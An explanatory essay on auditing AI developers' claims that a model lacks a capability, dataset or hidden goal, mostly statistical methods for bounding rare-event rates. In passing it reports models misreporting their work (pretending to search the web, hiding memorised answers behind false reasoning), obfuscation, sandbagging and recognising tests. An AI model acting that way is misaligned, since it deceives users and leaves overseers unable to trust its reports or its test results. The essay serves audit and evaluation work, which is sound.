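# Auditing developers' negative claims about model capabilities and training data

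## Negative claims and what would refute them

A negative claim is a developer's statement that an AI model lacks a named capability, dataset or behaviour. Developers of large language models publish such claims in system cards, which report a new model's test results, and in risk reports, which argue that a model is safe enough to use. Customers, insurers and governments rely on these claims, mostly without any means of checking them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check them, with deep access to non-public information. It calls part of this work verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true. The claim needs to be specific because a developer can word a negative claim so loosely that no test result would count against it.

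Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has made negative claims about a capability, a dataset and a hidden behaviour.

The capability claim comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, in which the company determined that the model does not cross the CBRN-4 threshold (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). To cross it, a model would have to raise a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic added that the case for ruling this out was less clear than it would have liked.

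The dataset claim appeared in an earlier version of the same card. Anthropic reported there that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of grid puzzles, which implied that the benchmark's public test set had stayed out. That was wrong. Anthropic had trained on a reshuffled mix of both sets, and it published a correction. (The scores in the card came from a separate, semi-private set of puzzles, which Anthropic had not used in training.)

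The claim about hidden behaviour comes from an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. Anthropic wrote, "We do not believe it has dangerous coherent goals", meaning goals that would make the report's main routes to harm more likely. In the same passage, Anthropic acknowledged that the model is willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions engaged in active obfuscation in rare cases.

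### What an auditor can look at

A language model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of text. Anthropic's training data for Opus 4.5, including the pretraining text, came from the public web up to May 2025, third parties, paid contractors, users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated internally. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a human or another program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

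A puzzle can reach a model as a web page in pretraining, as a worked example in fine-tuning, or as a scored task in reinforcement learning. A developer's claim that it did not train on the puzzle therefore has to cover every stage.

Many recent models also write out a chain of thought, which is text they produce while working toward an answer. It is useful evidence of how a model reached its answer, but it can be false, as an example below shows.

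An auditor with black-box access sends inputs and reads outputs, as a customer does. White-box access adds the weights and the intermediate calculations, and usually the ability to train the model further. Neither includes the training data or the company's internal records, which require separate permission. Anyone has white-box access to an open-weight model, since its developer has released the weights, but the data may still be private. Brundage and colleagues confine most of their proposal to closed-weight models, where the developer decides how much an auditor sees.

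### Why one success outweighs many failures

The claim that a model cannot do a task covers every prompt, every tool and every length of attempt, so one reproduced success refutes it. Repeated failures cannot prove it, because an auditor can only make a finite number of attempts.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can prove a model has at least a certain level of capability, but can't prove that it has no more. Its example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. The model initially exploited 5% of them. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding (the surrounding software that supplies tools and feeds results back), which raised the figure to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. An auditor who stopped after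 the first test would have reported its result accurately but greatly underestimated what the model could do.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set upper limits on capability, because nobody has a principled way to tell when they have elicited the best a model can do. That seems right for an unconditional claim that a model cannot do something. The argument is weaker against a claim about what particular people could do with particular means. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for human misuse, evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at eliciting the capability, though they doubt that current evaluators are. They don't make this exception for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester found.

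A success refutes a claim that a model can't do a task only if the success is genuine. While testing Opus 4.5 on questions from the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, Anthropic found a transcript in which the model's working led to the fraction 27903/32768. The question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, which was the correct answer. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation. A scoring script would have counted a success, but the transcript is no evidence that the model could solve the problem. Before an auditor announces a refutation, someone should repeat the task with fresh variants and check that the success didn't depend on human help or a leaked answer.

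Proxies cause a different difficulty. Nobody can run a state weapons programme as a test, so developers set easier tasks and reason that a model which fails those would fail the real thing. Passing the easier tasks removes that evidence but does not refute the claim, because the real thing may be much harder. Anthropic faced this problem with its AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.5 roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic had planned to rule this out straightforwardly. The company kept its negative claim and based it partly on a survey of 18 heavy users of the model, none of whom thought it could do the job. They may well have been right, but all 18 worked for Anthropic, and an outsider cannot rerun their judgement.

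Claims about training data are different because a corpus is finite. Someone could in principle prove that a document is missing by searching the corpus, provided the search covers all of it. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a paper that tests how well language models draw conclusions from missing information, has a rule that auditors could borrow. A missing fact supports a negative answer only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. If the evidence is partial, sampled, or complete for some other period or collection, the answer is "unknown". By that rule, an exhaustive search of the pretraining corpus can support the claim that a document is missing from that corpus, but whether the document is in the fine-tuning data remains unknown.

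The claim that a model has no hidden objectives is the hardest to audit. Auditors can test it with a honeypot, a staged situation in which the model could do harm and apparently get away with it. Barnett and Thiergart note that bad behaviour in a honeypot can show misalignment, but good behaviour can never robustly show alignment, since a capable model might recognise the test. Even bad behaviour may not refute the claim. Anthropic saw Mythos Preview take misaligned actions and still held that the model had no dangerous coherent goals, because it believed the model was trying to complete difficult tasks. That reading may be correct, but a developer should state beforehand what pattern of conduct would make it withdraw the claim, since otherwise it could reconcile the claim with almost any evidence.

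### Making a vague claim testable

An auditor can do very little with the claim "Model M cannot carry out cyberattacks" until the developer specifies the target, the success rate that matters, the conditions, the confidence level and the date.

The target should specify an outcome and an actor. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what a dangerous-capability evaluation should measure, beginning with the harmful outcome and its threshold, then the actor and the actor's existing resources. Testing what a novice can do with a model is therefore different from testing what a state agency can do with the same model.

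Small changes in a threshold's wording can decide whether a negative claim is true. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reports that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The same model could therefore meet the old threshold but not the new one. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, Anthropic describes the rewording as a clarification, not a change of substance. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new focus reasonable as a main scenario but worries that it leaves out every other route to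 a weapon. Auditors don't need to settle that disagreement, but they do need to quote the wording in force and, ideally, test against the earlier wording too.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats a negative claim about a model's success rate as a one-sided statistical test. The developer names a safety threshold *p*₀, the auditor runs *n* independent attempts and sees *k* successes, and the test determines whether those results justify concluding that the true success rate *p* is below *p*₀. The paper applies this test to published evaluations and shows that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, because they used too few attempts for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

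Conditions cover who uses the model, with which tools, for how long, and whether they can train it further. This last condition depends on security. If someone steals the weights, or the developer releases them, attackers can fine-tune the model as freely as the evaluators could, and a claim that assumed they couldn't no longer applies.

A date matters because models and assessments change. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic assessed overall alignment risk as very low. The next month, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse when they no longer hold, because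 a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer can at least say when it stopped gathering evidence. The cover of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk (2025) gives an evidence cutoff of 20 August and a completion date of 26 October, so readers know that the evidence doesn't cover the nine weeks in between.

With all of this filled in (the figures are illustrative), the sentence about cyberattacks becomes:

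> As of 1 October 2026, the exact version of Model M on file with the auditor takes control of the target machine in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts at intrusion exercises. The auditor draws the exercises at random from a private set. The model works without human help and has ten hours per attempt, a command line and any scaffolding the auditor chooses to build. The auditor may first fine-tune the model on up to 10,000 worked examples. The claim stands only if the results exclude a rate of 1 in 100 or more at 95% confidence. It expires after six months, or earlier if the weights, tools or safeguards change.

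This claim is much narrower. For instance, it doesn't cover a skilled intruder who uses the model as an assistant, so the developer would need a separate claim for that case.

If an auditor makes 100 independent attempts and one succeeds, that refutes the claim that the model "cannot" do the task, but not the claim that it succeeds in "fewer than 1 in 100" attempts. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100, at least one success would occur 63% of the time. Four or more successes would be strong evidence against the second claim, because they would occur less than 2% of the time at that rate. No successes would still leave the claim unproven, because that would happen 37% of the time at the same rate. A test of 100 attempts can therefore refute the claim or leave it undecided, but it is too small to confirm it. When every attempt fails, the upper bound the auditor can put on the success rate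 depends on the number of attempts.

### Distinctions that change the audit

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. CSIS notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, as when it helps a malicious user, or misaligned without being dangerous. Developers' propensity figures are easy to misread as capability figures. For example, Opus 4.5 gave harmless responses to 99.78% of single requests that broke Anthropic's usage policy, which measures how the model responds to a plain request, not what it could produce if it did not refuse. To test capability, the auditor needs the best performance anyone can get from the model, which requires a version without the refusals. Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions for this reason and counts the highest score from any version. To test propensity, the auditor leaves the model as customers get it and samples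 realistic situations. A propensity to deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, makes capability tests unreliable.

The same 99.78% shows the difference between absence and rarity, because it still leaves about one harmful response in 450. Whether that is small depends on how often people ask and whether they can ask again. Someone with a 1% chance of success per attempt, who can recognise a success and make 300 independent attempts, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An auditor checking for rarity therefore needs the expected number of uses and retries as well as the rate per attempt, and should not accept "we never saw it" in place of these figures.

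A claim that a text was not in the dataset is also different from a claim that the model did not learn its content. Anthropic filtered its corpus for copies and near-copies of benchmark questions, and later found that rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers had got through. A developer could truthfully say in such a case that it had removed the original questions, but the model could still have learned the answers. A document can also be in the corpus and leave no detectable trace in the model. A rights holder who wants to know whether a company used a book therefore needs an audit of the data, while someone who wants to know whether a benchmark score is meaningful needs to test the model on reworded or newly written questions.

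A false claim may be an honest mistake or deliberate concealment. The ARC-AGI-1 statement looks like a mistake, because Anthropic corrected it publicly and the reported scores did not depend on it. An auditor can catch mistakes by working from the developer's own files, rerunning the searches and comparing the records with one another. These checks are not enough if the developer chooses which files to hand over. The auditor then has to pick the samples, confirm that the model under test is the one in use, and find evidence that the developer could not have edited afterwards. Only the highest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels rules out material deception, and they say that level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

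## What repeated failures prove

Suppose an auditor sets Model M 100 independent intrusion exercises and it fails all of them. If its true success rate is *p*, it fails one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 10%, 100 straight failures would happen about once in 38,000 audits, so the auditor can dismiss that rate, but not a rate of 1%, where the chance is the 37% worked out earlier. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

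(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 failures the bound is 3.0%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of a zero complication rate, but only for more than 30 cases. With ten failures the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

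If 520 attempts all fail, the bound drops to 0.57%, or 1 in 174. The auditor needs 299 failures and no successes to get it below 1 in 100, and 2,995 to get it below 1 in 1,000, but no number of failures brings it to zero.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, every attempt would fail in fewer than 5% of such audits. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on how plausible each rate was before the test (the prior, in Bayesian statistics). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating that judgement openly, because priors meant to be neutral can conflict. After 520 failures, for example, two common neutral priors give average estimates of 0.19% and 0.10%. The paper also warns that upper bounds chosen for caution can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events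 have been Observed* similarly warns that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism.

Both criticisms are fair if someone uses the bound as an estimate of risk. But when a developer and an auditor disagree, the bound has the advantage that neither has to accept the other's prior.

If some attempts succeed, the auditor can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the same reasoning to any number of successes. After *k* successes, its upper limit is the success rate at which *k* or fewer would have a 5% probability. One success in 100 attempts raises the limit from 3.0% to 4.7%. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so it adds a lower limit and raises the upper one. For 520 failures with no successes, the upper limit is 0.71% instead of 0.57%, so an auditor should state whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided.

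### Testing a claim against a threshold

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a one-sided test that assumes the claim is false, meaning the model's true success rate is at or above the threshold. The auditor rejects that assumption only if so few successes would be improbable at the threshold rate. With a threshold of 1 in 100 and 95% confidence, the smallest test that can confirm the claim has 299 attempts, all of which the model must fail.

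A test may fail to confirm a true claim. The probability that it does confirm a true claim is called its power. If Model M succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, the 299-attempt test confirms the claim 74% of the time. If it succeeds once in 200, half the permitted rate, the test confirms the claim only 22% of the time. Larger tests can allow some successes. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 473 attempts that allows one success has a power of 92%, and a test of 628 attempts that allows two has a power of 97%.

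The required sample size therefore depends on a guess about the true rate. Developers seldom state this guess, but *KinyaMed* (2026) does. One of its targets was to show that a medical system labels critical cases as routine less than 1% of the time, using two-sided 95% intervals and at least 80% power. That takes 368 cases if no errors occur, 720 if the true rate is 0.2%, and 2,470 if it is 0.5%.

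The auditor can save attempts by checking the results along the way. Abraham Wald published a method for this in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test, and *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes its mechanics. Suppose the auditor picks an unacceptable rate of 1 in 100 and a comfortable rate of 1 in 1,000, and accepts roughly a 5% chance of error in each direction. The auditor then keeps a running score:

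- Each success adds ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.30.
- Each failure adds ln(0.99/0.999), or −0.00905.
- The test ends against the claim at +2.94 and in its favour at −2.94.

If every attempt fails, the sequential test ends after 326 attempts. One success before then raises the number of failures required by about 254. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs 628 attempts, while the sequential test averages about 410 if the true success rate is 1 in 1,000. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. The savings depend on the rates and error limits the auditor picks.

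The stopping rule has to suit the test. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every trial, and stops once it is significant, is certain to get a significant result eventually even if there is no effect. A developer could therefore "confirm" a negative claim that is false by testing until chance produces the desired result. Their alternative is to keep a running likelihood ratio and stop only when it reaches 20, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% whenever the auditor stops and however the auditor chooses the next case.

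How much a passed audit of this kind shows about a model depends on how well the auditor chose the cases. Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that did badly on chemistry questions and audited it with several strategies. The system often passed when the strategy was fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues note that these results were mathematically correct for those particular audits, but that readers could mistake them for evidence that the system was robust.

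The more capabilities an auditor tests, the greater the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model exceeds the threshold on 20 capabilities and the auditor tests each independently at the 5% level, that chance is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here raises the minimum number of failures in a row needed to clear each capability from 299 to 597.

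Holm's method gives the same overall guarantee as Bonferroni's and is less strict. *StepCOPS* (2026), a paper on choosing between language-model policies, gives an example with 24 hypotheses. Bonferroni's method compares every p-value with 0.00208 and confirms nine hypotheses. Holm's method raises the limit after each confirmation. By the tenth p-value, 0.00289, the limit is 0.00333, so that hypothesis is confirmed too. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use Bonferroni's method and a correction based on Simes' test, which compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni limit, the second smallest with twice that limit, and so on. Used alone, Simes' test can show only that at least one of the claims is true.

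An auditor needs this correction when each claim will stand on its own. If the only claim is that the model is below the threshold on all 20 capabilities, and the auditor will withhold it unless every test succeeds, a 5% error rate per test is enough. If that claim is false, the model reaches the threshold on at least one capability, and the test for that capability has at most a 5% chance of missing this.

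### The weight of a clean benchmark

A threshold test gives a yes or no answer, but an auditor may also want to know how far a clean result should change their mind. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result if the target is present by its probability if the target is absent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the ratio for benchmarks of prompts that try to draw harmful output from a model. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, but anyone can check the calculations. The harm rates they use are assumptions.

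Kaur compares a harm rate *p* with half that rate, because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction. After *n* harmless responses, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ. With 520 prompts and *p* at 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.073, so 520 harmless responses are about 14 times as probable at the lower rate. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, and they are only 1.3 times as probable. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, the ratio is 0.997, which is practically no evidence for the lower rate.

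An auditor needs 458 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold at a rate of 1 in 100, 4,602 at 1 in 1,000 and 46,049 at 1 in 10,000. The shift an auditor should demand depends on the stakes. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs a hundredfold shift, which takes 915, 9,204 and 92,097 clean prompts at the same three rates.

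Kaur then supposes that nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts. At that limit, a test cannot detect even a twofold shift in rates below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

The arithmetic is right, but the cut-off depends on the comparison rate and the budget. Comparing the high rate with zero instead of half that rate moves the cut-off to about 1 in 144,000. A budget ten times as large lowers it tenfold, and researchers at OpenAI have analysed about 1.3 million conversations in a single study. A limit of 100,000 therefore looks low for short prompts, though it is far too high for ten-hour intrusion attempts. Kaur's limit also assumes that the auditor samples passively, but rare-event methods can oversample riskier inputs and correct for it.

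The rule that a single success outweighs many failures holds for the claim that a model *cannot* produce an output, which Kaur treats separately. One of Kaur's findings about rates seems to contradict the rule. At a rate of 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful output. Both results favour the lower rate, however, since we would expect about five harmful outputs at the high rate and two or three at the lower one.

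Kaur applies the method to eight benchmark suites. These are the recomputed figures for five of them:

| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound after a clean run | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Chance if it is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
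| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | below 0.1% | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed for a threshold of 1 in 100, and none has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. Showing that one model is safer than another is even harder. If the old model's rate is 1 in 100 and the new one's is half that, the suites' power to detect the improvement ranges from 14.9% to 59.3%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

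The table compares the suites' sizes, not their quality. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur took the harm rates from published estimates, and describes those estimates as sparse and the chosen values as "defensible rather than authoritative". The exact values don't affect the conclusion that these suites are large enough for common harms and far too small for rare ones.

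### When attempts are not independent

All of these figures hold only if the attempts are independent. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from a few templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. In the extreme case, 520 prompts come from 52 templates and the model always treats the ten versions of a template alike. The auditor then has only 52 independent observations, and the upper bound after a clean run is 5.6%.

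Real cases usually fall between these extremes. The standard adjustment divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%.

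Kaur warns that this is only a rough method, because the exact interval requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own underlying rate. For the same example, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%. The rough method overstates the bound here, but both bounds are at least double what the auditor would report by ignoring the correlation.

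NIST, the US standards agency, has tested a related approach that uses mixed models to also estimate how difficult each question is. When the models were well specified, their accuracy estimates were similar to those from a simpler method, and they measured uncertainty more efficiently. The models require more assumptions, but evaluators can check some of these against the data.

Evaluators can also easily count the wrong thing, such as prompts instead of responses. According to Kaur, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a two-sided interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not report how many responses were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters for release, because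 users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate it from the card.

Human red-teaming has the same problem. An expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has carried out one trial, not 100. To get a second independent trial, someone else has to start from the beginning. Each trial can provide far more evidence than a prompt from a fixed list if the auditor knows how often the method finds a capability that is present.

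### When the test does not resemble use

An upper bound applies only to the mix of inputs the auditor tested. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all the harm comes from a kind of request that is very common in use but almost absent from the test. A test that finds no harm then places no limit on the harm rate in use.

Kaur also compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a common measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and only 0.057 against the real queries. This result matters for claims about everyday use but is weaker evidence about attackers, since attack benchmarks are supposed to look unlike everyday queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

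An average can also hide poor performance in one category. Zhou and colleagues audited a system that extracts facts about patients' lives from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. A clean benchmark has the same limitation. If 520 prompts cover 20 topics equally, each topic gets 26 prompts, and the upper bound for any one topic is 10.9%. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when a finite set of tests can support a guarantee across several environments at once. The number of tests required depends on a measure of how much the environments differ.

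Testing on real conversations is the obvious remedy. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked the replies for misbehaviour. This method also made it harder for the model to recognise the test. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own earlier work and classified each as a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

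Before looking at results from real use, the researchers registered a negative claim about GPT-5.4, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, the bound the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean conversations. Their audit of real traffic after release found no new kind, which is consistent with the claim. The evidence that the audit would have noticed one is thin, because it rests on a single earlier case in which the misbehaviour was fairly common.

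That case was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate. The researchers traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not to changes in what users asked. A confidence interval around the 1.7 would not have revealed the error, because simulating more conversations in the same faulty environment would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong rate.

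The researchers accept that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. New tools could also create failures that old conversations never reveal.

Outside auditors usually can't get private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they were based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons. An outsider could use WildChat to roughly identify which failures are common, but should not treat a bound from it as a bound on current use.

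### "No significant difference" and "no effect"

Some negative claims are about a model's effect on people, as when a developer claims that its model gives novices no meaningful help with dangerous laboratory work. The natural test compares novices who have the model with novices who don't, and a null result means the two groups did about equally well.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that mimic the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) and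 five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The difference was not statistically significant.

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. The data aren't evidence that the models made no difference. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls a result inconclusive when the interval contains both "no effect" and the smallest effect that would matter. By that definition, this result is inconclusive if a doubling of the success rate would matter.

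The trial was too small because far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. Using the success rate they observed without the models, they estimated that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. These figures add information beyond the p-value because Hong and colleagues chose the effect sizes themselves and took only the baseline from the results. The *Practical Guide* warns that power calculated after a trial only restates the p-value, but this applies only when researchers calculate it from the effect they observed.

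Other results from the trial suggest that the models more likely helped modestly than not at all. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The group with the models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The paper concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, a stronger claim than the interval for the main outcome supports. The result also applies only to mid-2025 models used by novices with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues say that it may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

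To support a claim of no meaningful effect, a developer needs an equivalence test. The developer first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. The test assumes that the true effect is at least that large, and the claim succeeds only if the data rule this out. A full equivalence test covers both directions, but only the upper side matters for a claim about dangerous help, so the auditor checks whether the whole interval lies below the margin. By that standard, the trial's main result would support "the models did not triple novices' success rate", but not "the models did not double it".

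The developer has to set the margin before seeing the data, or it could choose one just wide enough to contain the interval. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much AI graders' verdicts change with the wording of their instructions, treats changes below 0.02 as not practically meaningful. It discloses that this margin was chosen after the first grader's results were known. On one task, 13 of its 20 results came from samples too small to detect an effect of the size reported, and the paper does not count a small estimate from such a sample as evidence of a small effect.

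Ruling out a doubling of the success rate would have taken a much larger trial. If the models had no effect and 6.6% of novices succeeded with or without them, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power would need roughly 360 people in each group.

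## Tests that can miss, and tests that raise false alarms

An upper bound from repeated failures assumes that the auditor recognises every success. In practice a program or another language model often reads the outputs, and it overlooks some of the dangerous ones. A test's sensitivity, *s*, is the probability that it finds the target when the target is present. If a fraction *p* of outputs contain the target, the test correctly flags any one output with probability *ps*. The chance that it misses everything in *n* outputs is

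(1 − *ps*)ⁿ

An auditor with a perfect test needs 2,995 clean outputs to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If the test's sensitivity, *s*, is 40%, the auditor needs about 7,490. To correct the result of a finished test, the auditor divides the zero-event bound by *s*. After 520 clean outputs, a sensitivity of 40% raises the bound from 0.57% to 1.4%.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that checked AI agents as they handled transactions. The judge caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and it flagged nothing on one dataset. The paper concludes that a near-zero flag rate is uninformative about the true rate. This is right for the paper's own case, because the one-in-five figure counts patterns of defect and not individual outputs. But it is too strong for an auditor who knows what fraction of defective outputs the test catches. If that fraction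 is one in five, the auditor can still put an upper bound on the true rate, five times as high as the bound from a test that catches every defect.

The formula also assumes that the test is equally good on every output. A detector with an average sensitivity of 40% might catch nearly everything in English and nothing in other languages. Clean results would then put no upper bound on the rate in those languages, however many outputs were tested.

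### When most flags are false

A test's false-alarm rate, *f*, is the probability that it reports the target when the target is absent. Suppose 10,000 outputs include 10 that contain the target, and the test has a sensitivity of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags about 4 of the 10 true cases and about 100 of the other 9,990 outputs, so only about 1 flag in 26 is real. In general, the share of flags that are real is

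*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

*Agentic Security* (2026) gives this formula after a failure of its own testing software, which reported many successful attacks on a model. Most of these were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the simple text-matching scorers in most such software have a sensitivity of about 90% and a false-alarm rate of about 30%. If 1 attack in 100 succeeded, only 3% of the successes reported by such a scorer would be real.

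For rare targets, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more cases. If the test in the example caught all 10 true cases, 1 flag in 11 would be real. If it still caught only 4 but its false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, 2 flags in 7 would be real. Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate is high for a target this rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of items are true cases, about half the flags from a test with that false-alarm rate and 90% sensitivity are false.

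An auditor who only wants the overall rate can try to correct for both errors without reading the flags. The usual tool is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from epidemiology and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models that grade outputs. If *q* is the share of outputs flagged, then

true rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, *q* is 1.04%, and the formula correctly returns 0.1%. But chance alone can easily move the number of flags from 104 to 84 or 124, and the formula then returns −0.4% or +0.6%, so it can't distinguish 10 true cases from none or from 60. A small error in *f* also distorts the estimate. If the real false-alarm rate were 1.1%, the estimate would be about 0.36%, more than three times the true rate.

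*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate's variance grows with 1/(*s* − *f*)², so the formula becomes unstable when a test barely separates true cases from false ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals for the estimate. The error rates should come from a random sample of the same material, because a test may make more mistakes on difficult outputs than on a convenient validation set.

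The auditor can instead check the flags by hand. At an illustrative half hour each, 104 flags take 52 hours. If the developer claims that the model *never* produces the target, the auditor can stop at the first confirmed case, since it refutes the claim. An auditor who reads the flags in random order will reach that case after about 21 flags on average. Testing a claim about a rate requires checking all the flags or a random sample.

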